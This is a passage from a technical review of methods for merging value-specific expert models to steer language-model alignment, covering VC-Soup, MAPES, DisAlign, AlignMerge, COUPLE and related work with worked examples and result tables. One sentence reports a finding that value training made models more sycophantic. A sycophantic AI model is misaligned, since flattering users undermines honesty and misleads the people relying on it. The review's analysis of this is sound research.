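The group behind MVA later moved the correction from the weights to the data. In *VC-Soup*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that decorrelating the weights adds complexity without dealing with the underlying conflict. In the Anthropic dialogues, the response people preferred often scores higher on one value and lower on the other, and training on such pairs pushes the experts apart.

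For every preference pair, they calculate how much better the preferred response scores on each value. After putting the n scores on a common scale, they collect these gaps in a list g and compute

consistency = (g₁ + … + gₙ) / (‖g‖ √n)

A pair's consistency is the cosine between g and a list of ones. It equals 1 when the preferred response is better by the same amount on every value. A pair with gaps of +2 for helpfulness and +1 for harmlessness has a consistency of 0.95, while gaps of +2 and −1 give 0.32. With two values, a threshold of about 0.71 keeps only pairs in which the preferred response is better on both. The researchers train one DPO expert per value on the remaining pairs and merge the experts with coefficients that sum to one.

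VC-Soup beat MVA on all three values in their comparison. It scored 2.62 for helpfulness, 0.11 for harmlessness and 4.44 for honesty, compared with 2.11, −0.02 and 0.16 for MVA. MVA did better than plain merging on helpfulness and harmlessness but worse on honesty, where plain merging scored 0.68.

The paper also gives a reason to doubt MVA's ablation. The paper's plain merge scores 1.62 for helpfulness on the Anthropic dialogues, while the ablation reports −0.14 for what appears to be the same method and base model. The two papers used different test prompts and may have picked different coefficients. Even so, the 1.76 difference is slightly larger than the 1.70 gain attributed to the penalty in the ablation when coefficients sum to one.

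For separate control, the most useful numbers come from experts that Xu and colleagues tested alone in the VC-Soup paper. Applying one expert at full strength amounts to raising its coefficient from 0 to 1 while the other stays at 0. Subtracting the base model's scores gives two response matrices, one for experts trained on all the data and one for experts trained on the filtered data:

| | Helpfulness coefficient from 0 to 1 | Harmlessness coefficient from 0 to 1 |
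|---|---|---|
| Change in helpfulness, all data | +2.64 | −1.35 |
| Change in harmlessness, all data | −2.04 | +1.63 |
| Change in helpfulness, filtered data | +2.36 | +1.52 |
| Change in harmlessness, filtered data | +0.63 | +1.23 |

Filtering removes the conflict, since both off-target effects turn positive, but it doesn't make the controls independent. With filtered data, the harmlessness expert raises helpfulness by 1.52, which is 64 per cent of the helpfulness expert's effect. Before filtering, the figure was −51 per cent, so filtering reversed the sign of the off-target effect and slightly increased its relative size.

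Filtering also narrows the range of choice. Switching from one unfiltered expert to the other changes helpfulness by 3.99 and harmlessness by 3.67. With the filtered experts, the same switch changes them by only 0.85 and 0.59. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that stricter filtering shortens the Pareto front. This is probably hard to avoid, because filtering discards the pairs that show what to do when helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A user who prioritizes one value over the other needs a model that has learned this.

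MVA and VC-Soup also differ in the cosine similarities between their value vectors. Compared with those of ordinary DPO experts, MVA's are closer to zero and VC-Soup's are markedly higher. Both papers present their result as evidence of less interference, so low cosine similarity can't be the general reason merging works.

Both methods do produce vectors that lie closer together than those of ordinary experts. The VC-Soup paper derives a bound on the extra loss from merging that grows with the distance between the vectors, and at the midpoint it matches the bound given earlier. VC-Soup's vectors are close because they point in similar directions, while MVA's are nearly perpendicular, so they must be close because they are short. Shortness alone probably doesn't explain MVA's scores, since free coefficients below one also shorten ordinary vectors, and that helped much less in the ablation.

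### MAPES

Kim and Lee try to deal with conflict at every stage of their method, MAPES. It first assigns each preference pair to the value with the largest score gap. It then trains a separate adapter for each value, so training for one value doesn't change the weights for another. Pairs count for more when the preferred response is much better on the target value but not on the others. A merging rule combines the adapters, and a final round of training repairs the result.

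The merging rule extends a method called TIES, which works on one weight at a time. TIES keeps only the largest fifth of each expert's weight changes and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it adds up the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total. It then averages the changes that have this sign and ignores the others. If three experts change a weight by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3, the total is positive, so TIES drops the −0.3 and changes the weight by +0.3.

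Kim and Lee replace the plain average with a weighted one. For each value, they use 128 preference pairs to estimate the direction in which the base model would improve fastest on that value. Each expert gets a weight between 1 and 2, depending on how well its change agrees with the direction for its own value. If the expert whose change is +0.4 agrees best and gets a weight of 2, while the one whose change is +0.2 gets 1.5, the merged change is (0.8 + 0.3)/3.5, or about 0.31.

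A rule like this would be awkward to use as a control. If a user could multiply the third expert's change by a coefficient before the TIES merge, raising the coefficient from 1 to 1.9 would have no effect on this weight, because the total would remain positive. At 2.1, the total would turn negative, and the merged change would jump from +0.3 to −0.63. MAPES avoids this problem by offering no coefficients. It produces one fixed model, whose prompt includes target scores for the four values. Kim and Lee concede that these scores do not guarantee fine-grained control.

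They justify the weight-by-weight rule with the gradient measurements from the first section, a mean cosine of +0.51 and mixed signs at about 71 per cent of the weights examined. They argue that mixed signs make a single coefficient per expert a poor fit at most weights. But if every pair had the mean cosine of 0.51, the sum of the four gradients would have a cosine of about 0.8 with each gradient, so for small steps one shared direction would improve every value about 80 per cent as fast as that value's own best direction.

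MAPES had the highest average over five benchmarks on all four base models, beating the strongest alternative by 1.7 to 3.6 points. Its instruction-following scores fell below the base model's in a few cases. One benchmark, TruthfulQA, is contaminated for every method because 576 of its 817 questions also appear in the training pool, but MAPES scored about as well on the other 241.

The controls on Qwen2.5-7B show where the gains come from:

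| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 41.2 |
| Plain average of the experts, no further training | 46.4 |
| MAPES merge, no further training | 35.7 |
| MAPES merge, then ordinary DPO | 46.4 |
| MAPES merge, then DPO with a pull towards the experts | 49.0 |

Ordinary DPO after the merge recovers 10.7 of the 13.3 points between the bare merge and the full method, but this only matches plain averaging of the same experts. The other 2.6 points come from an extra term that keeps the model's word probabilities close to the experts' combined probabilities. The final training also uses data for all four values in one shared adapter, which isolated training was supposed to avoid.

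The merging rule still helps when the final training follows it. Replacing it with TIES lowers the average from 49.0 to 47.3, and using random directions instead of the preference gradients lowers it to 44.7, so the gradients carry information. Replacing the four experts with a single one trained on the same data gives 46.0. Kim and Lee reasonably treat this as support for separate experts, not as proof that the gradients conflict.

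MAPES also improved harmlessness, which was not a training target. The average score on two harmlessness tests rose from 37.0 to 58.0 on Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.9 to 53.8 on Llama-3.1-8B. Almost all of the Qwen gain came from one test, where the score rose from 32.8 to 72.4. Kim and Lee note that harmlessness is correlated with the trained values in their data, and they don't claim to know how the improvement happened. Most users would welcome it, but on Qwen it is also a 21-point off-target effect on a behaviour that has no separate control, in a method meant to keep values separate.

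### Moving one control alone

None of the four papers reports what happens when one coefficient in a merged model rises while the others stay fixed. MVA could support such a test because its coefficients are free, but Xu and colleagues used them to search for good models. They did apply each value vector alone to the base model and found that it performed about as well as an ordinary DPO vector. This suggests that the penalty preserves the intended effects, which form the diagonal of the response matrix. The VC-Soup experts show both the intended and the off-target effects, but only at full strength and with the other expert absent. When Kim and Lee changed the weights in a plain average of their experts, all four coefficients changed at once. OrthAlign has no coefficients to change.

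## The view that what experts share should be kept apart from what is specific

MVA's penalty applies to all dependence between value vectors, even when two values reinforce each other. The DisAlign method keeps the overlap but moves it into its own component, so that the remaining parts can serve as separate controls.

*Disentangling Consensus and Value-Specific Representations for Controllable Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs* (2026), which introduced DisAlign, traces the problem to the training data. Real preference data mix several correlated values, so the experts come out nearly alike, and changing one expert's share of the merge also moves other values. DisAlign first extracts a "consensus anchor" and a consensus subspace, a set of directions that capture what the experts share. It then removes the consensus from each expert and breaks what remains into directions by spectral decomposition.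 It uses these directions to build value-specific subspaces that a user can adjust separately.

The abstract reports better disentanglement and more accurate control than existing methods on three datasets with different value frameworks. This claim is hard to assess because the abstract gives no formulas or figures and doesn't define its measure of disentanglement. The *DisAlign* code repository describes a workflow that trains one low-rank adapter per dataset and then merges the adapters. A small example can show what separating the shared and specific parts could achieve.

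### An ideal split and a practical one

Take honesty and helpfulness again, with value vectors of length one and a cosine of 0.6. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a *consensus component* s, which both experts share, and a *value-specific component* of its own:

v₁ = s + d₁

v₂ = s + d₂

If s, d₁ and d₂ are all perpendicular, the inner product of v₁ and v₂ is the squared length of s. That squared length is therefore 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for each value-specific component. Give each component its own coefficient, and let each behaviour improve along its own value vector as before. The response matrix is then:

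| | Consensus coefficient up by 1 | Honesty-specific coefficient up by 1 | Helpfulness-specific coefficient up by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in honesty | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Change in helpfulness | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

On this view, keeping the shared part separate should give each of the two values a control that affects only that value, and the part that moves both values its own control.

Finding s is difficult. The developer has only v₁ and v₂, and no weighted sum of them equals s, because every such sum also contains some d₁ or d₂. The obvious estimate is the average of the two vectors. Subtracting it from v₁ leaves (v₁ − v₂)/2, and subtracting it from v₂ leaves (v₂ − v₁)/2. These residuals are exact opposites, so the developer has only one independent control. Raising it by one unit moves half a unit of weight from the helpfulness expert to the honesty expert, which increases honesty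 by 0.2 and lowers helpfulness by 0.2. This is the same artificial conflict that arises when coefficients must sum to one.

More experts make the average a better estimate, because their value-specific components partly cancel out. If every pair of value vectors has a cosine of 0.6, the effects are:

| Number of values | Consensus coefficient, effect on every value | Value-specific coefficient, effect on its own value | Value-specific coefficient, effect on each other value |
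|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Ideal split | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |

This kind of approach should therefore work better for a psychological theory with ten values than for helpfulness and harmlessness alone. DisAlign's consensus subspace can hold several directions, which would help if some values share something that others lack. But each direction added to the consensus subspace leaves less for the value-specific controls.

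Real values probably have a large consensus component, since the gradients Kim and Lee measured for four values overlap considerably. The mixed signs they found at 71 per cent of the weights don't rule this out. If the four gradients at each weight came from a normal distribution with pairwise correlations of 0.5, their signs would still be mixed at 60 per cent of the weights. Looking for the consensus only at weights where all the experts have the same sign would miss most of it.

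### Why distance in weights can mislead

So far, "perpendicular" has had its ordinary meaning, which treats every weight as equally important. In a real model, a small change to one weight can alter many answers, while a much larger change to another has almost no effect. DisAlign takes what its abstract calls an information-geometric perspective. Information geometry compares models by their predictions, and its standard tool is *Fisher information*:

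F = E[ ∇log p(y|x) ∇log p(y|x)ᵀ ]

Here p(y|x) is the model's probability of answer y to prompt x, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and E is the average over prompts and the model's own answers. F is a table with one row and one column per weight. A small weight change Δ shifts the model's output distribution by about ½ΔᵀFΔ in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

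Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, illustrate this with a two-weight model whose Fisher matrix has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Moving the first weight by 0.1 produces a divergence of about 0.045, while moving the second by the same amount produces 0.005.

This changes which vectors count as similar. The Fisher version of the cosine is

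uᵀFw / √(uᵀFu · wᵀFw)

The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular in the ordinary sense. With the matrix diag(9, 1), however, their inner product is 9 − 1 = 8 and each has a squared length of 9 + 1 = 10, so their Fisher cosine is 0.8. It is high because they agree on the first weight, which matters much more than the second. The ordinary cosine can also suggest a serious conflict where the Fisher cosine shows none. The vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, but their Fisher cosine is zero.

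Each vector makes some answers more probable and others less probable. The Fisher inner product uᵀFw is the average product of the two vectors' changes in log probability. A Fisher cosine near 1 means that both vectors make nearly the same answers more probable.

For value experts, there is also a theoretical reason to prefer it. The objective behind DPO rewards improvement on a value and subtracts β times the KL divergence from the base model. Close to the base model, the best weight change for value i therefore maximises

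gᵢ · Δ − (β/2) ΔᵀFΔ

where gᵢ is the gradient of behaviour i. The solution is vᵢ = F⁻¹gᵢ/β, so gᵢ = βFvᵢ, and the entry gᵢ · vⱼ in the response matrix equals βvᵢᵀFvⱼ. If two value vectors are perpendicular in the Fisher sense, the off-target effects between them are zero. This argument doesn't need the earlier assumption that each behaviour improves along its own value vector. It does assume that training reaches the optimum, that all the experts are close to the base model, and that one Fisher matrix fits the prompts of every value. A few hundred training steps on separate datasets may not satisfy any of these.

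The matrix is also far too large to compute in full. For a model with 8 billion weights, it would have 64 billion billion entries, so practical methods keep only the diagonal or a few of the strongest directions.

*Functionality-Oriented LLM Merging on the Fisher–Rao Manifold* (2026) applies the same idea to averaging. Its method searches for the merged model whose predictions have the smallest total distance from the experts' predictions, because ordinary averages of very different models can lose much of the variation in their activations and become far less accurate.

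### AlignMerge

Roy and colleagues use Fisher information to protect safety while merging experts for other skills. Their method, AlignMerge, chooses the merged weight change δ that minimises the sum of three terms:

Σₖ λₖ (δ − Δₖ)ᵀG(δ − Δₖ)

λ_align · (Pδ)ᵀF_A(Pδ)

λ_bud · [ max(0, A_min − A) ]²

The first term is the distance from the experts' weight changes Δₖ, measured with the Fisher matrix G. Roy and colleagues show that minimizing this term alone gives the plain weighted average of the experts, whatever G is. G therefore affects the merge only when another term conflicts with this one.

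The second term supplies that pull. F_A is a Fisher matrix estimated from safety prompts, and P keeps only its strongest directions, along which a small step changes the model's answers to those prompts the most. The term penalizes moving the merged model only along these directions. With Roy and colleagues' toy matrices, G = diag(9, 1) and F_A = diag(4, 0), and with λ_align = 1, the first weight moves only 9/13, or about 69 per cent, as far as in the plain average, and the second moves the full distance.

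The third term penalises the merge if its alignment score A falls below a chosen fraction of the base model's score. Roy and colleagues use the Alignment Quality Index (AQI) as this score, which measures how cleanly a model's activations separate safe from unsafe content. The weights λₖ are also larger for experts with higher alignment scores.

On Llama-3 8B, they merged the base model, a safety-tuned model and task experts:

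| | AQI | Toxic answers (%) | Helpfulness | Movement along protected directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.62 | 18.4 | 76.8 | 0 |
| Safety-tuned model | 0.78 | 6.1 | 75.4 | 0.18 |
| Plain average | 0.59 | 22.7 | 81.1 | 0.31 |
| AlignMerge | 0.77 | 8.3 | 81.5 | 0.16 |
| AlignMerge without the second term | 0.70 | 14.7 | 81.3 | 0.24 |

AlignMerge is nearly as safe as the safety-tuned model and about as helpful as the plain average, but it is less clear why. The second term penalises any movement away from the base model along the protected directions, including movement that makes the model safer. The safety-tuned model moved further along those directions than AlignMerge did and had the best safety scores, so movement is a poor measure of damage. The preference for well-aligned experts may explain much of the improvement over the base model.

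The third term's effect is harder to explain. Its minimum can't exceed the base model's AQI of 0.62, so the term should be zero for any model that scores higher. Yet removing it lowered AQI from 0.77 to 0.71. Perhaps it matters earlier in the optimisation, or the researchers applied it to smaller sets of prompts. Because AQI guides the merge, the toxicity results are better evidence than the AQI scores.

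AlignMerge shrinks the whole safety row of the response matrix, so no other control moves safety very much. That would suit a developer who wants users to adjust style or helpfulness but never safety. But AlignMerge doesn't separate the other values from one another, and it would also weaken a control meant for safety.

### Counting the shared part repeatedly

The consensus component s also affects how well a merged model works. If each of four experts is the sum of s and its own specific component dᵢ, adding them gives 4s + d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄, while averaging them gives s plus a quarter of each specific component. In both cases, s is four times as strong relative to each specific component as it was in the experts.

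In *When Shared Knowledge Hurts*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue that this over-counting damages merged models. Most earlier methods looked for conflicts between experts, but Li and colleagues found large positive overlaps, mostly in the strongest directions of the merged weight change. They find these directions by singular value decomposition, as OrthAlign does, and measure each direction's strength by its singular value.

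Their correction, singular value calibration, compares the merged model with each expert along every output direction u. The response of expert i is aᵢ = uᵀΔWᵢ, where ΔWᵢ is its weight change in one layer. When the merge adds the experts, its response is the sum of theirs. Li and colleagues then compute how strongly the merge reproduces expert i's own response:

pᵢ = (a_merge · aᵢ) / ‖aᵢ‖² = 1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (aⱼ · aᵢ) / ‖aᵢ‖²

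A pᵢ of 1 means that the merge reproduces the response at its original strength. A higher number means that other experts have added to it. For K experts, the method multiplies the direction's singular value by

γ = K / Σᵢ max(α, pᵢ)

where α is a floor that keeps γ from growing too large. The direction itself doesn't change. If four experts have identical responses, each pᵢ is 4 and γ is 0.25, so one copy remains. For two equally strong responses with a cosine of 0.6, each pᵢ is 1.6 and γ is 0.625.

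If the cosine is −0.6 instead, each pᵢ is 0.4. With the default floor of 1/K, which is 0.5 here, γ is 2, so the method doubles a direction on which the experts conflict. Setting α to 1 prevents this by allowing only reductions. In Li and colleagues' tests, reductions alone gave consistent improvements, but results were mixed when the method also strengthened some directions.

The largest gains were in image classification. With eight tasks and a small CLIP model, the correction raised the average accuracy of plain task arithmetic from 68.9 to 81.9 per cent, while the separate experts averaged 90.5 per cent. With 14 tasks, plain task arithmetic scored 46.4 per cent, worse than the 56.6 per cent of the model before any task training, and the correction raised it to 63.1 per cent. On Llama 2 7B, the correction raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 46.1 to 52.2,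 and the score on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, from 49.1 to 51.7. On the eight image tasks, it added only 0.8 points to a merging method that already makes the experts' singular directions perpendicular, probably because that method had removed much of the over-counting.

These results support the claim that shared directions can hurt a merge, but the experts were for tasks rather than values. An image classifier should respond about as strongly as the expert for its task, so a stronger response is an error. Values have no natural level to compare against in this way. In the example with honesty and helpfulness, adding both experts at full strength raises each behaviour by 1.6, and multiplying the merged change by 0.625 brings both increases back to 1. This scaling is an improvement only if the honesty expert already had the right amount of honesty.

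Li and colleagues also tried to favour one task at a time by computing γ from that task's pᵢ alone. The targeted task usually improved the most, but calibrating for car recognition also improved scene recognition, and tasks from distant domains could get worse. Rescaling a direction that several experts use changes all of them, so this correction can't provide separate controls by itself. *DC-Merge* (2026) instead evens out the strengths within each expert before merging, then combines the experts in a shared set of perpendicular directions. This gives weaker components more influence but doesn't show whether a user could adjust them separately.

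### Shared values or shared habits

The common part could contain habits that the experts learned from similar training data, although the name "consensus" suggests that it contains what the values have in common. Kim and Lee's four experts, for example, all learned from UltraFeedback, and their system prompts all gave the name of a value and a target score from 1 to 5 in the same format. Part of what these experts share may be a response to that format, or the general style of highly rated answers.

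The strongest reason to doubt this view is that Arora and colleagues found that training on each value they tried made models more sycophantic. A consensus component from such experts would probably include sycophancy. Keeping it at full strength would preserve that fault, but removing it could also remove something that honesty and helpfulness really share.

The common part may also be much broader than a value. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether language models distinguish moral, grammatical and economic good. They found that the three were often mixed up in the models' behaviour, embeddings and activations. If value experts rely on a general sense of "good", the consensus could include grammatical good as well as moral good.

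*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) provides some evidence in the other direction. It compared how models express ten basic values from psychology with and without a prompt that asks for them. For each value, it split the activation directions for the two conditions into a shared part and a part unique to each. The shared part carried the meaning of the value and worked across languages. But it was shared between two ways of expressing the same value, which is a much easier case than a part shared between different values, such as honesty and helpfulness.

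Mathematics alone can't establish what a component means. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a component can predict people's choices well without matching any stable value or social group. They recommend checking whether the component stays the same when the data are resampled and whether it works on new questions. If researchers name it after a value, people should confirm that the name fits. The same caution applies to DisAlign's value-specific components as well as its consensus. For example, a direction left over from the honesty expert is specific to that expert, but it might encode a habit of hedging more than honesty.

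### Who controls the consensus

The choice of experts partly determines the consensus, even if nobody's preferences change. With one honesty expert and one helpfulness expert, moving one unit along their average raises both behaviours by 0.8. If the developer adds a second, identical honesty expert, the same step raises honesty by 0.87 and helpfulness by 0.73. Wu and Bodhwani make this point about mixtures of perspectives, where splitting one perspective into two gives it more influence if all are weighted equally. This is a realistic problem for values, because Kim and Lee train separate experts for honesty and truthfulness, which overlap a great deal.

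Someone also has to decide how strong the consensus should be. DisAlign's abstract says values can be adjusted independently but doesn't specify who sets the shared part. If the developer fixes it at full strength in the ideal split, raising the honesty-specific coefficient from 0 to 1 moves honesty only from 0.6 to 1.0. The same would hold for harmlessness if it shared the consensus. This guaranteed minimum might suit a hospital but be too high for a crime novelist. A separate consensus coefficient would let users lower the minimum, but changing it would move every value at once.

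Removing the consensus weakens every value. In the ideal split, the honesty expert at full strength raises honesty by 1, of which 0.6 comes from the consensus and 0.4 from the honesty-specific component. Without the consensus, that component needs a coefficient of 2.5 to produce the same increase. The weights then lie about 1.6 times as far from the base model as the original honesty expert did. Under Kim and Lee's bound, the possible error of the linear prediction grows with the square of that distance, so it is 2.5 times as large. Both the coefficient and the possible error increase as the experts become more similar. At a cosine of 0.9, the coefficient would have to be 10, and the possible error would be ten times as large. Value-specific controls are therefore weakest for nearly identical experts, which DisAlign's abstract presents as the problem to solve.

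## The view that related values should not be fully independent

Defenders of this view argue that values are related and that controls should reflect those relations. An answer can't become much more concise without becoming less thorough, and a model that becomes more caring should presumably become more benevolent too. The other views treat such off-target effects as faults to remove or, at best, side effects to live with. If this view is right, the ideal response matrix has some non-zero entries off the diagonal.

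### Schwartz's circle of values

Much of this work relies on a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He identifies ten of them:

| Value | Goal |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
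| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Success by social standards |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that could harm others or break norms |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature |

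The table lists the values in their order around a circle, so universalism is also next to self-direction. Conformity and tradition share one position. Neighbouring values have similar motivations, and a single action can often serve both. For example, a person who pursues achievement often also gains power. Values on opposite sides tend to require conflicting actions, as when seeking personal success gets in the way of helping others. Schwartz sums up the circle in two oppositions. Self-direction and stimulation oppose security, conformity and tradition, while power and achievement oppose universalism and benevolence.

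Schwartz (1996), in *Value Priorities and Behavior*, measures each of the ten values with a list of narrower ones, and both "honest" and "helpful" are listed under benevolence. On this theory, honesty and helpfulness in the running example are two aspects of one value, so a cosine of 0.6 between their experts would not be surprising.

### What the circle predicts for a response matrix

Schwartz arranges ten values in a circle and derives a rule for how they relate to any other variable, such as a vote or an attitude. The association is highest for one value and falls steadily in both directions around the circle to the value with the lowest association.

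He tested the rule with 90 students, who rated their values and then divided money between themselves and an anonymous partner. The cooperative choice was to keep 2.5 shekels and give 2. The alternatives were to keep 2.5 and give nothing, or to keep 3 and give 1. Cooperation correlated at 0.38 with benevolence, 0.12 with conformity, 0.01 with tradition, −0.08 with security and −0.37 with power, the same order in which these values appear around the circle.

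These correlations resemble one row of a response matrix, with cooperation as the behaviour and the ten values as the controls. But they come from comparing different people, so they don't show that making someone more benevolent would make them more cooperative.

To turn the rule into numbers, suppose that the circle's nine positions are equally spaced and that each effect is the cosine of the angle between two values. Raising the universalism coefficient by one unit would then have these effects:

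| Behaviour | Change |
|---|---|
| Universalism | 1.00 |
| Benevolence, self-direction | 0.77 |
| Conformity, tradition, stimulation | 0.17 |
| Security, hedonism | −0.50 |
| Power, achievement | −0.94 |

The full matrix would be symmetric, which roughly fits the near-symmetric effects Liu and colleagues measured. It would also have rank two, so the ten controls could produce only two independent kinds of change. No setting could raise universalism without changing any of the other nine values. Real values surely have more content than their positions on the circle, but the example shows how much control a developer would give up by copying the circle exactly.

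The theory fixes only the order of the values, not their spacing or even which entries are positive. Rudnev, Magun and Schwartz (2018), in *Relations Among Higher Order Values Around the World*, combined the ten values into four groups and measured the correlations between groups in 104 countries. Two pairs of groups generally correlated negatively even though they are neighbours on the circle: openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) with self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence), and conservation (security, conformity and tradition) with self-enhancement (power and achievement).

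These correlations probably arise partly from the scoring method. Rudnev and colleagues score each value relative to the person's average across all values, so a higher score on one lowers the others, much as with merge coefficients that sum to one. They defend the method by arguing that the relative importance of values guides behaviour. Still, a developer who copied these correlations into a response matrix would also copy that constraint.

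### COUPLE

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Value Alignment of Large Language Models*, Guo, Yao and colleagues (2025) criticise existing methods for treating values as independent and equally important. Their method, COUPLE, gives a model a target score from 1 to 5 for each value and revises the model's answer to fit those scores. It changes the prompts but not the model's weights.

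COUPLE uses a structural causal model, which specifies which variables influence which others. The values and the question determine a set of "concepts", short phrases about how each value bears on the question, and the concepts and the question determine the answer. The method then works in three steps:

1. A language model reads an existing answer, extracts its concepts and infers the value scores behind them.
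2. If these scores are too far from the targets, COUPLE replaces them with the targets.
3. The language model writes new concepts for the target scores and builds a new answer from them, keeping unrelated features such as style where possible.

In one example, the question is whether schools should abandon uniforms. The original answer defends uniforms and scores 5 for tradition and 1 for self-direction. With targets of 5 for self-direction and 4 for hedonism, the new answer supports letting students choose their clothes, mainly for self-expression, and mentions comfort as a bonus.

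The causal model has no arrows between the values, so changing the target for self-direction doesn't change the target for tradition. The relations between values matter only when the language model writes the concepts. Under the rules in its prompt, a high score for an opposing value should weaken a concept's support for the target value, and a high score for a related value should make the concept reflect both values. Guo and colleagues wrote these rules themselves rather than estimating them from data.

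They tested COUPLE on 396 questions made from a collection of arguments, with Schwartz's ten values, and on a set of 1,360 moral dilemmas, with 50 values. A separate language model scored the answers. The table gives the error, meaning the distance between the target scores and the scores of the answers:

| | Arguments, GPT-4.1-mini | Arguments, DeepSeek-R1 | Dilemmas, GPT-4.1-mini | Dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 |
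|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.79 | 2.75 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Prompt that states the values | 2.18 | 1.72 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Best competing method | 1.98 | 1.72 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| COUPLE | 1.43 | 1.08 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| COUPLE without the causal model | 1.87 | 1.84 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Guo and colleagues define the error as an average over values, but an average of 3.79 is hard to believe when the largest possible error is 4. The figures for the arguments may be totals over several values, so comparisons make sense only within a column. Human judges also preferred COUPLE in 64 per cent of comparisons with the prompt that states the values. On two smaller open models, COUPLE's prompts did worse than a simpler planning prompt, and Guo and colleagues had to fine-tune the models on COUPLE's outputs to outperform that prompt.

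These are good results for COUPLE, but they support this view less than they seem to. Removing the causal model also removes the step that infers the values behind the original answer, so the last row doesn't isolate the benefit of modelling relations between values. The error measure also rewards a model for hitting each target separately. If raising benevolence also raises universalism above its target, that counts as an error even if the two values are related. COUPLE uses knowledge about related values to get closer to independent control.

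The targets may also have been fairly easy to combine. Guo and colleagues took the targets for the arguments from surveys of ten countries and from five clusters of survey respondents, so real populations hold these combinations of values. The scoring scale itself also creates some conflict. A score of 5 means that a value is the most important one in the answer, and 4 means that it matters but is not the most important, so two values can hardly both receive a 5, however compatible they are.

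### VALUEFLOW

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user asks for several values at once. They also steered mainly with prompts, which told the model to answer as a person who strongly values something (+2), slightly values it (+1), slightly rejects it (−1) or strongly rejects it (−2). The study covered ten models and 32 values from four theories, including Schwartz's.

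To measure the result, a judge model repeatedly ranked each answer against five reference texts of known intensity for that value. A statistical model then converted the rankings into a score from −10 to 10. Kim and colleagues chose rankings because direct ratings were unstable. When several models rated the same texts, their ratings conflicted on whether a text supported or opposed a value in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for rankings.

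For each theory they chose two similar pairs of values, two opposed pairs and one mixed pair. They steered each pair at (2, 2), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−2, −2), and compared the scores with those of the unsteered model. In similar pairs the effects were roughly additive, and the balance between the two values followed the requested ratio. In opposed pairs the models tended to favour one value at the expense of the other. When the prompt asked the models to reject both values, often one score fell sharply while the other barely fell or rose slightly.

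This pattern fits Schwartz's circle, but an opposed pair at (−2, −2) is a strange test of conflict because a person can care little about both conformity and pleasure. The models may simply have associated rejecting one with embracing the other.

Kim and colleagues then set five values at once, at intensities of +2, +1, +1, −1 and −2 in five arrangements. The value at +2 dominated. Values with negative targets mostly moved towards neutral without becoming negative, and some values with positive targets fell. For instance, conformity could fall when universalism was at +2, even if its target in the prompt was positive.

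In VALUEFLOW, the positive target usually prevailed when related values had targets of opposite sign. A fixed response matrix can't reproduce this. In the circle example, the entry between universalism and benevolence is 0.77, so setting universalism to +2 and benevolence to −2 should change universalism by 2 − 1.54 = +0.46 and benevolence by −0.46, with each weakening the other equally. The VALUEFLOW result shows that the effect of one control depends on how the others are set, which testing one control at a time would miss.

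It is less clear that merged experts would behave this way. A prompt describes a whole person, so the model has to portray someone who cares strongly about humanity but rejects kindness to friends. Merging adds weight changes, and the combination doesn't need to be coherent. Kim and colleagues also tried steering through activations, but this gave only limited control.

Another test supports the claim that some values should move together. Asking for caring and dependability raised benevolence, with an effect broadly similar to asking for benevolence itself. Caring is part of what benevolence means, so a control for caring that left benevolence unchanged would be broken.

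### Which pairs need a control

If two values always improve together, a developer may not need separate controls for them at all. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, tried to predict this before training. They used MODPO, an extension of DPO that trains a model on a weighted mix of two objectives. In place of DPO's β · d, where d is the gap in log probability ratios between the preferred and rejected responses, the loss uses

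z = (β · d − (1 − w) · m) / w

Here w is the weight on helpfulness, which was the first objective in every pair of objectives, and m is how much better the more helpful response scores on the second objective. A positive m lowers z, so training pushes harder on response pairs where the more helpful response is also better on the second objective. Each value of w requires its own training run.

Tsoi and Dönmez tested two predictors. One is a correlation measured in the reference model, a copy of the base model that they had already fine-tuned on helpful answers. They generated one answer per prompt, scored it on both objectives and correlated the scores across prompts. The other is the conflict rate, the share of response pairs in the training data for which the two objectives prefer different responses. They then trained models at five or so weights and checked whether both objectives improved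 over the reference model:

| Second objective | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.98 | 0.03 | All |
| Coherence | 0.91 | 0.07 | All |
| Complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | Two of five |
| Longer answers | −0.16 | 0.23 | One |
| Shorter answers | 0.16 | 0.77 | None |
| Honesty | 0.85 | 0.18 | None |
| Instruction-following | 0.88 | 0.16 | None |
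| Truthfulness | 0.81 | 0.19 | None |

The predictors do well on the first five rows, which use HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, but fail completely on the other three, which use UltraFeedback, a dataset rated by GPT-4. Predicting joint improvement whenever the correlation was above 0.8 would be right for only two of five pairs.

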